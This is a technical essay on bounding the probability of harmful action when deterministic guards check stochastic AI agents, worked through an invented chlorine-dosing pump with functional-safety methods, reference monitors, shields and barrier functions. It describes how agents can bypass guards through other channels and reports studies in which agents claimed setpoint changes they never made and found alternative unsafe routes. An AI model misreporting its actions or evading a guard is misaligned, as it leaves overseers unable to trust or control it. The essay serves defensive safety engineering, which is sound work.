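# Bounding the probability of harmful action when deterministic guards check a stochastic AI agent

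## The agent, the guard and the claim to be supported

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, or another learned policy, takes actions as well as producing text. It might send an email, run a command on a computer or change a machine's setting. The model chooses its output partly at random, so it can act differently in the same situation, and nobody can list in advance every action it might take. Engineers who connect such a model to equipment therefore tend to put a second program, the guard, between the two. The guard applies fixed rules to allow or block each action. It is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same ruling on the same action in the same circumstances.

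Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with automatic protection, has methods for estimating how often a device like the guard fails. Its standards define four bands of required dependability, called safety integrity levels. Those methods were developed for equipment that, unlike a language model, has a narrow job. The open question is whether a model and a guard together can support a claim such as "less than one harmful action in a thousand years of operation", and on what evidence.

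### A model that proposes, a guard that decides

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes the arrangement in three steps. The model proposes one action, in a fixed format and from a finite list of action types. A checker that contains no language model compares the proposal with the policy and the current context, and returns "allow" or "deny". If the result is "allow", trusted code translates the proposal into the real command. The model never issues that command itself, and persuasive wording has no effect on the checker's decision.

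A second language model could do the checking instead. *OperAItor* (2026) compared both kinds of check on agents that handle faults in a simulated chemical plant. With the small model Llama 3.2 3B as the agent, the plant stopped in 13 scenarios when nothing checked the actions, in 7 with deterministic checks, and in 15 with a language model as judge. With three other small models, the checked versions all had 5 to 8 stops, so the simulation is weak evidence against language-model judges in general. A better reason to use a deterministic guard is that an assessor can read a short fixed program, test it and sometimes prove things about it, while a second language model adds a second unknown failure rate.

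Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, ran this arrangement on real equipment, letting language-model agents change one setpoint per run in an air-drying plant at a Korean research institute. Every command went through the same fixed code, which checked whether the agent had permission for that setpoint, whether the value was in range, whether a person had written to the plant recently, and whether the change respected limits on step size, cumulative change and waiting time. Over 14 live runs, 61 commands reached this code and it refused 25. Fifteen of the refused commands named a setpoint outside the agent's permission, but the researchers had not told the agents which setpoint they could use. The agents reached the target in 12 runs. In at least four they also reported setpoint changes that they had never made, so an assessor has to count from the guard's log and ignore the agent's account.

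In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and counterparts in six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical plant. The guidance mainly addresses machine learning and language-model agents because they raise more complex safety questions than older automation does.

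### The dosing pump

Water treatment is a realistic setting for an example. In *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026), a language model proposes how much water to drain and for how long, and its prompt lists the actuators it may use. The plant described here and all its figures are invented.

A pump adds chlorine solution to drinking water. Every six minutes an agent reads the sensors and proposes a pump setting, which makes 10 proposals an hour and 87,600 a year. The guard checks three things:

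- the setting lies between 0 and 40 litres an hour;
- it differs from the present setting by no more than 4 litres an hour;
- the interlocks hold, an interlock being a condition that must be true before an action may proceed (here, that water is flowing past the injection point).

If any check fails, the pump stays as it was. The operator will tolerate 0.001 overdoses a year, where an overdose means water leaving the plant with more chlorine than the legal limit.

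That target allows one overdose in 87.6 million proposals, or one in a thousand years of operation. This means a 2 percent chance of an overdose during a plant's 20-year service life, or about one overdose a year across a thousand such plants.

### Why a bound, and not a proof or a score

A proof would be better than a probability if it covered the right thing. Someone might well prove that the guard never passes a setting above 40 litres an hour, but that would not show whether 30 is too much for the water flowing that morning. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) point out in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that a proof of correctness is relative to a specification, which may itself be flawed. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found no system with formally grounded guarantees for whole tasks. On one benchmark,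 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language kept the right meaning. Engineers would presumably write the pump's rules themselves, so that figure does not apply to them, but they would still have to translate "do not overdose the town" into limits on a pump.

A benchmark score has a different defect because it summarises behaviour on selected tasks, whereas reliability concerns future use under stated conditions. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) takes this distinction from older work on software. Many benchmarks favour difficult cases because those expose weaknesses, but a pump agent would spend most of its year on easy ones. Counting the faults found doesn't give a failure rate either, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao cites a study of nine large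 IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each surfaced roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, compared with 0.2 for removing a single fault that surfaces every five years.

It may seem odd to give a deterministic guard a failure probability at all, since an input that defeats it once will defeat it every time. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, remember software experts who rejected the notion of software reliability on exactly this ground. The reply, which most engineers now accept, is that nobody knows beforehand which circumstances trigger the failure or when they will arise. Call a proposal that the guard ought to block a demand. Let P(x) be the chance that the next demand is of kind x, and let F(x) be 1 if the guard fails on x and 0 if it does not. The probability of failure on demand,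 or pfd, is then

pfd = Σ P(x) F(x),

with the sum running over every kind of demand. F depends on the guard and P on the plant. Suppose the guard wrongly passes a proposal only when a flow sensor has just restarted. Where one demand in 1,000 follows a restart, the pfd is 0.001. Better sensors that cut this to one in 100,000 bring the pfd down to 0.00001, and the guard's code is the same as before.

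### What the claim has to state

Zhao gives a specimen claim for a customer-support model. The operator accepts one version of the service, for one billing-dispute conversation, only if the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure is below 2.5 percent, for customers with a stated pattern of use and within a stated period. The threshold is hypothetical, but the form is what a safety claim needs. For the pump it becomes:

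> With 95 percent confidence, this version of the agent and guard causes at most 0.001 overdoses a year at a plant with the stated operating profile.

The operating profile is the distribution of inputs that the system meets in use. Altering any part of the sentence produces a different claim.

The claim first needs a definition of harm. If harm means only overdosing, a disinfectant pump that never runs counts as safe, even though the water goes out undisinfected. Counting underdosing as well may turn an agent's superb record into a terrible one.

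The unit matters just as much. A rate of 0.001 overdoses a year equals about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. It also equals 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ a proposal, but only if the agent makes 10 proposals an hour. At 20 an hour, the same rate per proposal allows 0.002 overdoses a year. A rate per demand also depends on how often the model's proposals break a rule. At 10 proposals an hour, if one in 1,000 breaks a rule, the guard faces about 88 demands a year and may fail on at most one in 87,600, counting every failure as an overdose and ignoring all other causes. At the refusal rate in Joo and Kim's runs, 25 in 61, it would face about 36,000 demands a year and could fail on at most one in 36 million.

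The claim also needs a confidence level, which people often leave out. Suppose an assessor is 95 percent sure that the guard's pfd is below 0.0001. Bloomfield and colleagues work out the worst-case probability that the guard fails on the next demand. Let y be the bound and x the probability that the bound is wrong. In the worst case, there is a probability x that the guard always fails and a probability 1 − x that its pfd is y, so the probability of failure is x + (1 − x)y, or x + y − xy. With x = 0.05 and y = 0.0001, this is about 5 percent, nearly all of it from the doubt about the bound. To support an overall figure of 0.001 with a bound of 0.0001, an assessor needs 99.91 percent confidence in the bound.

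This worst case is pessimistic because a flawed guard will rarely fail every time. Experts' judgements show a milder version of the same effect. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 safety experts to assess a safety function from a description. Three gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90 percent confident that its pfd was below 0.01, but their answers implied an average pfd of 0.01.

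The last part is the profile. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9 percent on one reading test and 55.2 percent on another. A user who asked nine easier questions for every harder one would get right answers about 87 percent of the time, and a user with the opposite mix about 59 percent. The pump's profile changes with the seasons. A clean record from a dry summer, when the flow barely moves, is very little evidence about the week when a storm muddies the river. An attacker who chooses the inputs replaces the profile altogether.

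### Chance in the world and doubt about it

The claim includes both a rate and a confidence because there are two kinds of uncertainty, which Littlewood and Rushby distinguish using the example of a coin. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss. Engineers call this uncertainty in the world aleatory. Someone who does not know whether the coin is fair also has uncertainty about the world, which engineers call epistemic. Tossing the coin many times reduces the epistemic kind but not the aleatory kind.

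The two can yield the same number for a single toss. A fair coin lands heads with probability 1/2. A coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails also lands heads with probability 1/2, as far as anyone can tell beforehand. Over ten tosses the probabilities differ. The fair coin gives ten heads with probability 1/1,024, and the trick coin does so with probability 1/2. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, warn structural engineers about the same effect. Epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent on one another, and an analyst who mislabels it may miss that dependence.

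The difference matters for long-run claims. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing the next n tasks without a failure, when the tasks are drawn independently from a stated profile. If each task has a known failure probability p, the reliability is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the pump, the probability of a year of 87,600 tasks without a failure would be 0.999 if p were the tolerable 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, but the actual value of p is unknown.

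Two guards can have the same probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001 and still carry different risks. An erratic guard is known to fail with probability 0.001 on each demand, independently of the others. A doubtful guard has a 99.9 percent chance of being flawless and a 0.1 percent chance of failing every time. Both have an expected one failure in 1,000 demands, but the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent for the erratic guard and 0.1 percent for the doubtful guard, which would then fail all 1,000 times. If the doubtful guard were installed at a thousand plants, it would work at all of them or at none. A single correct block would show that the doubtful guard is flawless, whereas testing cannot lower the erratic guard's pfd, which is already known.

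### Four routes to an overdose

An overdose can come about in four ways. Their rates add up, and the total has to stay below 0.001 a year.

The guard may wrongly allow a proposal that breaks a rule, for example because a programmer mixed up two units or because the guard compares the new setting with an out-of-date reading of the old one. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) measures only this kind of failure. The guard's probability of imperfection is the assessor's probability that any such flaw exists.

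An agent can cause harm within the rules even when the guard has no flaw. Suppose the pump is running at 30 litres an hour and the flow of water halves overnight. A proposal to stay at 30 is in range, changes nothing and satisfies the interlock, because water is still flowing. The guard passes it, and the chlorine concentration doubles. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes this limit in a real system, where an agent runs a machine that coats X-ray mirrors. The safety layer constrains the machine but has no model of the coating process, so the builders judge the coatings separately. Inaction can also cause harm within the rules. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) observes that guard models mostly check for forbidden actions, which leaves out the duties an agent neglects. In one of Joo and Kim's runs, the agent issued no command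 for over three hours while reporting five setpoint changes. If the agent at the dosing plant issues no command, the pump stays at its last setting, so it makes sense to count silence as a proposal to change nothing.

An agent can also bypass the guard. Bhattarai and Vu's guarantee covers only tools whose calls pass through the checker, and a plant can be changed in other ways. At Joo and Kim's plant, operators can change setpoints from the control software or a web page, and past incidents include a sweep of setpoint changes from outside the agent's server. The dosing agent might hold a password for such a page, or might email the night operator to ask for a change. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment with agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking 94 percent of unsafe actions left fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents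 found other unsafe routes. They caution that this rests on a single study.

Finally, a false block can cause harm. The flow halves again, and this time the model correctly proposes to cut the pump from 30 litres an hour to 15. The change exceeds the limit of 4, so the guard blocks it and the pump stays at 30. The guard has worked as designed and caused an overdose. Littlewood and Rushby note a related drawback in systems where either of two channels can trigger a shutdown, which is that the second channel makes a missed shutdown less likely but may make an unwanted one more likely. For the pump, a tighter step limit allows less harm within the rules but more false blocks, so the operator cannot reach 0.001 simply by tightening it.

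## What a deterministic guard can and cannot rule out

A deterministic guard can be consistently wrong, because it enforces a mistaken rule exactly as written. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model turn written customer-service policies into rules for a guard. From the clause "authenticate the user before any action", the model produced a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could have got past it. Another rule required confirmation before eight tools that only read data, so a customer would have had to approve a check on a flight's status. Yu and colleagues' automatic checks repaired or rejected 37 percent of the draft rules for an airline and 13 percent of those for a shop.

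Determinism is still useful because the guard always gives the same verdict on the same input, so an engineer needs to check that verdict only once. The input includes everything the guard reads: the proposal, the sensor values, the clock and whatever it has stored from earlier proposals.

### The conditions for a reference monitor

Security engineers worked out what such a program needs half a century ago, when the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, describes a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of authorised uses. It has to meet three conditions:

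- nobody can tamper with it;
- every attempt passes through it;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson shows how GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, failed to meet the requirements for a reference monitor. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system was working on the user's behalf, such as during input and output. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have helped, because it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions and testers had broken into it several times.

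The hard part of guarding a tool-using agent is making every action pass through the guard. Many guards sit at the point where the agent's software hands out tool calls. *Kairos* (2026) points out that such a guard receives only the actions an agent declares. An agent might declare only that it is running a script, which then sends a file across the network. *Kairos* therefore puts its monitor at the host computer's input and output and closes every other channel. *Tether* (2026), a guard for agents that type commands into a terminal, holds back file changes and network requests and releases them only if the policy permits everything the agent has done so far. At the dosing plant, the guard should be the only thing the agent's computer can reach that can move the pump, so the agent should not have the password for the control web page.

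Tampering is easier to prevent if the guard runs on separate hardware. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a guard whose core is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. The agent may propose calls but may not change the policy or issue approvals. This restriction works only if the agent uses the intended interface, because the design does not isolate arbitrary Python code running in the same process. The dosing guard could run on its own controller, with limits that only an engineer on site can change.

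The size condition is easy to misjudge because a guard depends on more than the code that makes the decision. Shivakumar and colleagues proved properties of the Lean core, but they still have to trust the Python code that translates the policy and passes messages, the Lean compiler, the tools and the people who give approvals. The dosing guard's three comparisons would fit in a few lines, but the code that reads the flow sensor, converts the units and drives the pump is also part of the guard, so an assessor has to examine it too. Even then, Anderson's conditions assume that the hardware works, and physical security requires other measures.

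### Guards that check the request

The simplest guard is an allow-list. Anderson draws it as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in the cells. The dosing agent's row would allow it only to read the sensors and propose a pump setting. An allow-list can rule out whole kinds of harm, such as draining the chemical tank, but it does not limit how the agent uses an allowed tool.

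Argument checks, such as the pump's range and step limits, restrict the values inside a call. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses small true-or-false tests on a tool's arguments and the state of a database. On a benchmark of simulated customer service, the checks cut the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for the shop. Those figures count only breaches of the clauses in the benchmark's reference rules, so they would miss a harm that no clause mentions. Argument checks also need arguments with a fixed meaning, which terminal commands often lack, as *Tether* notes. For example, a command to delete every file that matches a pattern doesn't specify which files those are.

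A permission can also be tied to one task. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that must send the public parts of a private report to Alice, once. Before the agent starts, the application sets three requirements: the message must come from the function that removes private fields, the address must come from a particular directory, and there may be only one attempt. The agent refers to stored values by labels that the guard resolves, so it cannot pass off the raw report as the public summary. The guard uses up the permission before the mail tool runs, so a failed attempt still counts.

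When permissions can be used only a limited number of times, loosening one can create both a false block and a new way to cause harm. Suppose a task may delete file B once and file A once, and the guard tries the permissions in that order. Deleting A and then B works. If an administrator widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission, and the guard then blocks the deletion of B. The agent can also delete A twice, which it could not do before.

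*ConfGuard* (2026), a guard for agents that plan machine maintenance, checks whether a value is physically consistent with a calibrated model of the machine. It could run alongside a guard that checks where a value came from, since the two would catch different faults.

### What the guard has to be told

An interlock makes the verdict on a command depend on the machine's condition. In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) give the example of the command "set machine speed to 100 RPM", which is safe when the machine's light curtain (a beam that senses people) is clear and unsafe when something interrupts the beam. They prove that no check on the text alone can be right in both cases.

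Let σ(c, s) be the correct verdict, allow or block, on command c in machine state s. Suppose σ(c, s₁) and σ(c, s₂) differ for two states s₁ and s₂. A check that uses only the command's text is a function f(c), so it gives the same verdict in both states, and one of the two is wrong. Choosing the verdict at random does not improve the expected result. If the check is right in s₁ with probability q, it is right in s₂ with probability 1 − q, so the expected number of right verdicts is always 1 out of 2.

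The same argument applies to any check that receives identical inputs in two states that need opposite verdicts, as the dosing guard does. Suppose each litre of solution contains 25 grams of chlorine and the legal limit is 4 milligrams per litre of water. A setting of u litres an hour in a flow of F cubic metres an hour then gives 25u/F milligrams per litre. A setting of 30 therefore gives a legal 2.5 milligrams per litre at a flow of 300, but an overdose of 5 at a flow of 150. The guard receives only the new setting, the present setting and the fact that water is flowing, which are the same in both cases, so better code cannot distinguish them. The guard needs the flow reading to apply the rule 25u/F ≤ 4.

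Taukoor and colleagues also tested four language models as judges of such commands. They wrote 15 pairs of cases, drawn from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Each pair combined one command with two machine states that required opposite verdicts, and in 12 pairs the states differed in a single variable. A model got credit for a pair only if both verdicts were correct. The researchers asked each question five times and used the most frequent answer.

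| Model | Pairs right, command only | With the rules added | With rules and machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

The three successes without machine state came from models that gave varying answers to identical prompts, so they were luck. Given only the text of all 50 cases, 33 of them unsafe, Mistral 7B allowed every command and scored 34 percent, while Mistral Small denied every command and scored 66 percent. Neither could distinguish safe cases from unsafe ones, which ordinary accuracy would not have revealed. When the researchers swapped the states within each pair, Mistral Small reversed both answers correctly in 14 pairs, which suggests that it was using the state values.

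The experiment is small, and the researchers wrote the commands and most of the rules themselves. They did not run the commands, and the machine state they supplied was always complete and current. The models are also small by present standards. A larger model would probably use the machine state better, but it could do no better without it. A simple program that applied the rules got all 15 pairs right, but this shows only that the inputs were sufficient, because the same rules defined the right answers.

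A guard that is given the state can still allow a harmful action, because the flow may change between the check and the action, or a faulty sensor may give both the model and the guard a wrong reading.

### Shields and barrier functions

An interlock checks only the present state, while a shield also blocks actions that are safe now but lead to a state with no safe way out. Engineers compute the shield from a model of the environment called a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state.

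Suppose the flow at the dosing plant is always either 300 or 150 cubic metres an hour, and changes only at the moment of a proposal. At the lower flow, the highest legal setting is 24 litres an hour. If the pump is running at 30 when the flow halves, the step limit lets it drop only to 26, which is still illegal because it gives 4.33 milligrams per litre. A shield therefore allows nothing above 28 at the higher flow, since the pump can drop from 28 to 24 in one step. This works only if the shield can replace the agent's proposal with its own. A guard that can only block proposals leaves the pump at its current setting, so it has to keep that setting at 24 or below at all times.

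A classical shield guarantees that the system never reaches a bad state, whatever the agent does, and that the shield never interferes with an agent that would have been safe without it. Both guarantees hold only within the model. The drawback is that the shield blocks any action that could lead to harm, however unlikely, so it keeps the pump from exceeding 28 even if the flow halves only once in a century.

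An operator who tolerates 0.001 overdoses a year might prefer a shield that allows a little risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can keep both guarantees in general once the tolerated probability of harm lies strictly between zero and one. The counterexample has five states: a start state, A, B, "harm" and "no harm". The start state leads to A or B with probability one half each. In both A and B, the agent can choose a safe action or one that is certain to cause harm.

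Suppose each run puts the system in situation A or situation B with equal probability, and the tolerated probability of harm is one half. An agent that chooses the harmful action only in A is acceptable because it causes harm half the time, and so is an agent that chooses it only in B. A third agent chooses it in both situations and always causes harm. If the guard blocks the harmful action in A, it interferes with the agent that is harmful only in A. If the guard allows the action in A, it has to block it in B to stop the third agent, and then it interferes with the agent that is harmful only in B. This happens because the probability of harm is defined across all possible runs, while the guard observes only one run and has no information about what the agent would have done in the other situation.

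Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. An optimistic shield calculates risk as if the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the situations that did not arise. It never interferes with an acceptable agent, but a reckless one can exceed the tolerated risk. A pessimistic shield calculates risk as if the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible in those situations. It keeps to the limit, but in their experiments it allowed only what a classical shield allows. A saturated shield permits a set of risks fixed in advance, for example the harmful action in A but never in B, chosen so that permitting any more would break the limit. The researchers build towards such shields from logs of past choices, adding a choice only if the total risk stays within bounds. The guarantee still holds if the shield is updated between runs, but it can fail if the shield is updated during a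 run.

For the pump, a classical shield adds to the overdose rate only through flaws in the shield or errors in the model. A shield that permits some risk also adds that risk, and calculating the addition requires knowing how often the flow actually halves.

Control barrier functions do a similar job without a list of states. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, mention them as one way to build a safety filter, which pairs a monitor with a fallback action. A barrier function h assigns a number to every state, zero or above if the state is safe and negative if it is not. In a system that moves in steps, the guard allows an action only if

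h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(present state),

where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative. For the pump, h could be 4 minus the chlorine concentration. With γ = 0.25, one proposal may close at most a quarter of the gap to the limit, so from 2.4 milligrams per litre the concentration may rise to 2.8.

The proof holds only if every safe state has at least one available action that satisfies the inequality. The pump at 30 litres an hour has no such action when the flow halves, so this h is not a valid barrier function for it. A valid h would have to account for the possible drop in flow and the step limit, and would impose much the same restriction as the shield.

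### When the rule and the harm come apart

On 12 May 1997 American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, levelled off at 16,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It rolled steeply to both sides and fell more than 3,000 feet, and during the upset the main flight displays went blank. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the US accident investigator, attributes this to a check in the computers that drove the displays. If an incoming value changed implausibly fast, the computers restarted and tested themselves for several seconds. The threshold for roll angle was 40 degrees a second. A faulty sensor could produce such a reading, but on this flight the aircraft was actually rolling that fast.

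The captain reported that the displays were gone for two to three seconds, leaving the crew with only the standby instruments. The NTSB (1997) attributed the stall to the crew's failure to maintain airspeed, so the monitor did not cause the upset, but it did remove the displays when the crew most needed them.

Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did not fail, because its specification called for a reset when the aircraft rolled faster than 40 degrees a second. The designers used a fast roll as a sign of bad data. Littlewood and Rushby argue that it makes no sense to call such a sign perfect, as one might a program, because it sometimes matches the real event and sometimes misses it. It has a reliability that depends on the operating profile. In ordinary flight an airliner hardly ever rolls that fast, and Airbus knew of no earlier reset during an upset, so the rule had presumably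 worked well until the aircraft stalled.

On Flight 903, the rule triggered when nothing was wrong with the data. Harm within the rules is the opposite error, where no rule triggers when one should. Suppose the dosing agent makes ten proposals a year that would cause an overdose, and nine of them break a rule. A guard that enforces its rules perfectly still allows one overdose a year, a thousand times the tolerable rate of 0.001 a year. To meet that rate, the rules would have to cover all but one in 10,000 of the harmful proposals.

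Guards on software agents can also allow harmful actions that satisfy their rules. Yu and colleagues' guard allows payments only to people whom the user has named or who already appear in the account's history, so an attacker can still divert a payment to a known payee. In Shivakumar and colleagues' example, a compromised directory could supply the wrong address for Alice, and the guard would correctly follow its rule and allow the message. They state that a monitor cannot enforce a rule missing from its policy.

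The remedy is to choose rules closer to the harm. Littlewood and Rushby discuss an Airbus A340 that lost two engines in 2005 because the tanks feeding them were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. One of its warnings was for low fuel in those tanks, but Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed. That would have revealed the trouble much earlier and seems unlikely to raise false alarms. For the dosing plant, a limit on the calculated concentration is closer to the harm than a limit on the pump setting, and a chlorine analyser in the outgoing water would be closer still, though each improvement adds a sensor that can fail.

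### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Some harms result from a series of steps that are each harmless. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) gives the example of an agent with a file reader and a web client. Each tool passes its own security check, but together they allow the agent to read an internal document and post it to an outside server. At the dosing plant, ten proposals that each raise the pump's rate by 4 litres an hour take it from 0 to 40 within an hour without breaking the step limit.

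A guard that keeps a record of earlier actions can prevent this. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, describes one with only two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves the guard to the second state, in which it blocks all messages. The dosing guard could similarly limit the total change over an hour.

Schneider also proves a limit on every guard that watches a single run and stops it when necessary. Such a guard can enforce only rules whose violation becomes certain at a definite moment, whatever happens later. "Nobody waits more than a minute" meets this condition, but "nobody waits forever" does not, since any wait might still end. A plant could replace "the water eventually gets chlorine" with "the pump never stays off for more than ten minutes while water flows". A guard that can only block actions would detect a breach of the new rule but could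 not start the pump.

Stricter rules stop more harmful sequences but also more harmless ones. For example, the ban on sending after reading would block a harmless email if the agent had read a calendar first. *Kairos* eases this tradeoff by delaying some effects, such as by applying file changes to a copy until the guard has more information. A dosing plant cannot do this with chlorine that is already in the water.

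Two runs can together break a policy that each obeys by itself, so a record of one run is not always enough. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) proves that a guard detects none of these violations if it examines one run at a time and never flags a compliant run. Nine language models approved almost all of the actions when they screened them one by one, but flagged the problem when they saw both runs. Similarly, if a second pump dosed the water downstream and each pump added 2.5 milligrams per litre, both guards would record a legal dose, but the town would receive 5 milligrams per litre, which is over the limit.

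The guarantees that runtime monitors offer for language-model agents cover only single steps or short horizons, as Dantas and colleagues found.

### Systems with no safe state

A guard that can only block actions works only when doing nothing is safe. Pandya and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car heading for an obstacle, where refusing to steer causes the crash. They define the safe set as all the states from which some way of acting avoids failure forever. To test whether a state is in this set, they use a margin such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. They calculate the smallest margin that each way of acting would lead to, then take the largest of these values. If it is negative, failure is already unavoidable. A guard has to intervene while the system is still inside the safe set, and it needs a fallback action that keeps it there. Pandya and colleagues train a small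 language model to provide both the monitor and the fallback, but this model is harder to assess than the short, readable program of a deterministic guard.

Littlewood and Rushby point out that when a monitor shuts down a malfunctioning aircraft subsystem, the aircraft loses that subsystem's function, and something else on board has to take over. A reactor is easier to protect because shutting it down puts it in a safe state.

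The dosing pump has no safe state of its own, since holding the setting and stopping the pump can both do harm. The plant as a whole might have one if it can close its outlet valve and supply the town from a storage tank, but only until the tank runs dry. The safety claim then also depends on the valve working. If the guard has to close the valve ten times a year to hold back overdosed water, and the valve sticks once in every 1,000 attempts, valve failures alone would let through an average of 0.01 overdoses a year, ten times the operator's target.

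## Safety integrity levels and how a risk target is divided

Before buying an outlet valve, the operator of the dosing plant would want to know that a valve that sticks once in 1,000 attempts sticks too often. Functional safety engineers work this out by starting from the tolerable rate of harm and calculating how reliable each protective device must be. Their general standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in every industry. Some industries have their own versions, such as IEC 61511 for process plants.

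### From a tolerable rate to a required level

Engineers estimate how often harm would occur without protection, compare that with the tolerable rate, and assign the difference to safety functions. A safety function keeps equipment in a safe state, or returns it to one, when a particular hazard arises. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, offers example methods but does not fix a safety integrity level for any function, leaving the choice to the user.

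Suppose one in 10,000 of the dosing agent's proposals would cause an overdose if it took effect, a figure the operator would have to support by testing. At 87,600 proposals a year, an unguarded pump would cause 8.76 overdoses a year. To meet the target of 0.001, the guard has to reduce the risk by a factor of 8,760, so it may pass at most one in 8,760 harmful proposals, a pfd of 0.000114.

IEC 61508 has two measures for each safety integrity level (SIL):

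| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The on-demand measure applies to functions that are needed at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (Brissaud and Oliveira, 2015) reports that in practice such demands come between once in 10 years and once in 10,000 years. The hourly measure applies to functions that act more often or continuously. Railways use hourly rates, and *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives examples from the Copenhagen Metro, where speed control is SIL 4 and door management is SIL 3.

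The two measures give different levels for the dosing guard. Its pfd of 0.000114 falls in SIL 3, but 0.001 overdoses a year is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which falls in SIL 2. The columns agree only when a demand comes about once every 10,000 hours, or a little over a year. At that frequency, a pfd of 0.001 produces 10⁻⁷ failures an hour, and both figures are on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. The dosing guard faces a demand every 1,000 hours, so the same pfd produces ten times as many failures an hour. Each band is a factor of ten wide, so the two measures differ by one level.

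The dosing guard faces nearly nine demands a year, so the hourly column applies. The on-demand column suits devices that engineers can test and repair between demands. If a relay in the guard stuck in the position that lets everything through, a yearly test would find it after six months on average, and by then about four harmful proposals would have reached the pump.

The hourly column also has a weakness, because it does not account for how often the model proposes harmful actions. This makes sense for the relay, which wears out regardless of what the model proposes and, once it has failed, lets through the next harmful proposal whenever it comes. A flaw in the guard's code does harm only when a proposal triggers it, so a model that makes ten times as many harmful proposals will probably trigger it about ten times as often. The operator could therefore take the level from the hourly column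 and also set a maximum pfd for the code.

A level is also too coarse to replace the target. A guard that barely qualifies for SIL 2, at 9 × 10⁻⁷ failures an hour, would allow 0.0079 overdoses a year, about eight times the tolerable rate. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* equates SIL 4 with one failure in 100,000 years, which is the strict end of a band that extends to one in about 11,000 years.

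### Layers of protection

Large process plants mostly use layers-of-protection analysis to decide how much each safeguard must contribute. The analyst lists the events that could start an accident, estimates how often each occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the pfd of every safeguard in the way:

rate of harm = frequency of the starting event × pfd₁ × pfd₂ × …

The analyst then adds the results for all starting events and compares the total with the tolerable rate. These frequencies describe accidents, and an attacker who chooses the inputs can change them.

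At the dosing plant, the starting event is a harmful proposal, which occurs 8.76 times a year. The guard is the only safeguard, so it has to provide the whole risk reduction and may pass only one harmful proposal in 8,760. If the operator installed a chlorine analyser in the outgoing water that closes the outlet valve, and this second safeguard failed once in ten demands, the guard could pass one in 876 and still meet the target. This calculation multiplies the two failure probabilities, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If the guard took its readings from the same analyser, one faulty analyser could defeat both.

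IEC 61511 limits how reliable an analyst may assume an ordinary control system to be, meaning the computers that run the plant from day to day and were not built to a safety standard. The limits come from the 2016 edition, which IEC (2026) still supplies with a 2017 amendment. If the control system serves as a safeguard, the analyst may claim at most a tenfold risk reduction. If its failure starts the accident, the analyst may not assume a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour, or 0.088 a year.

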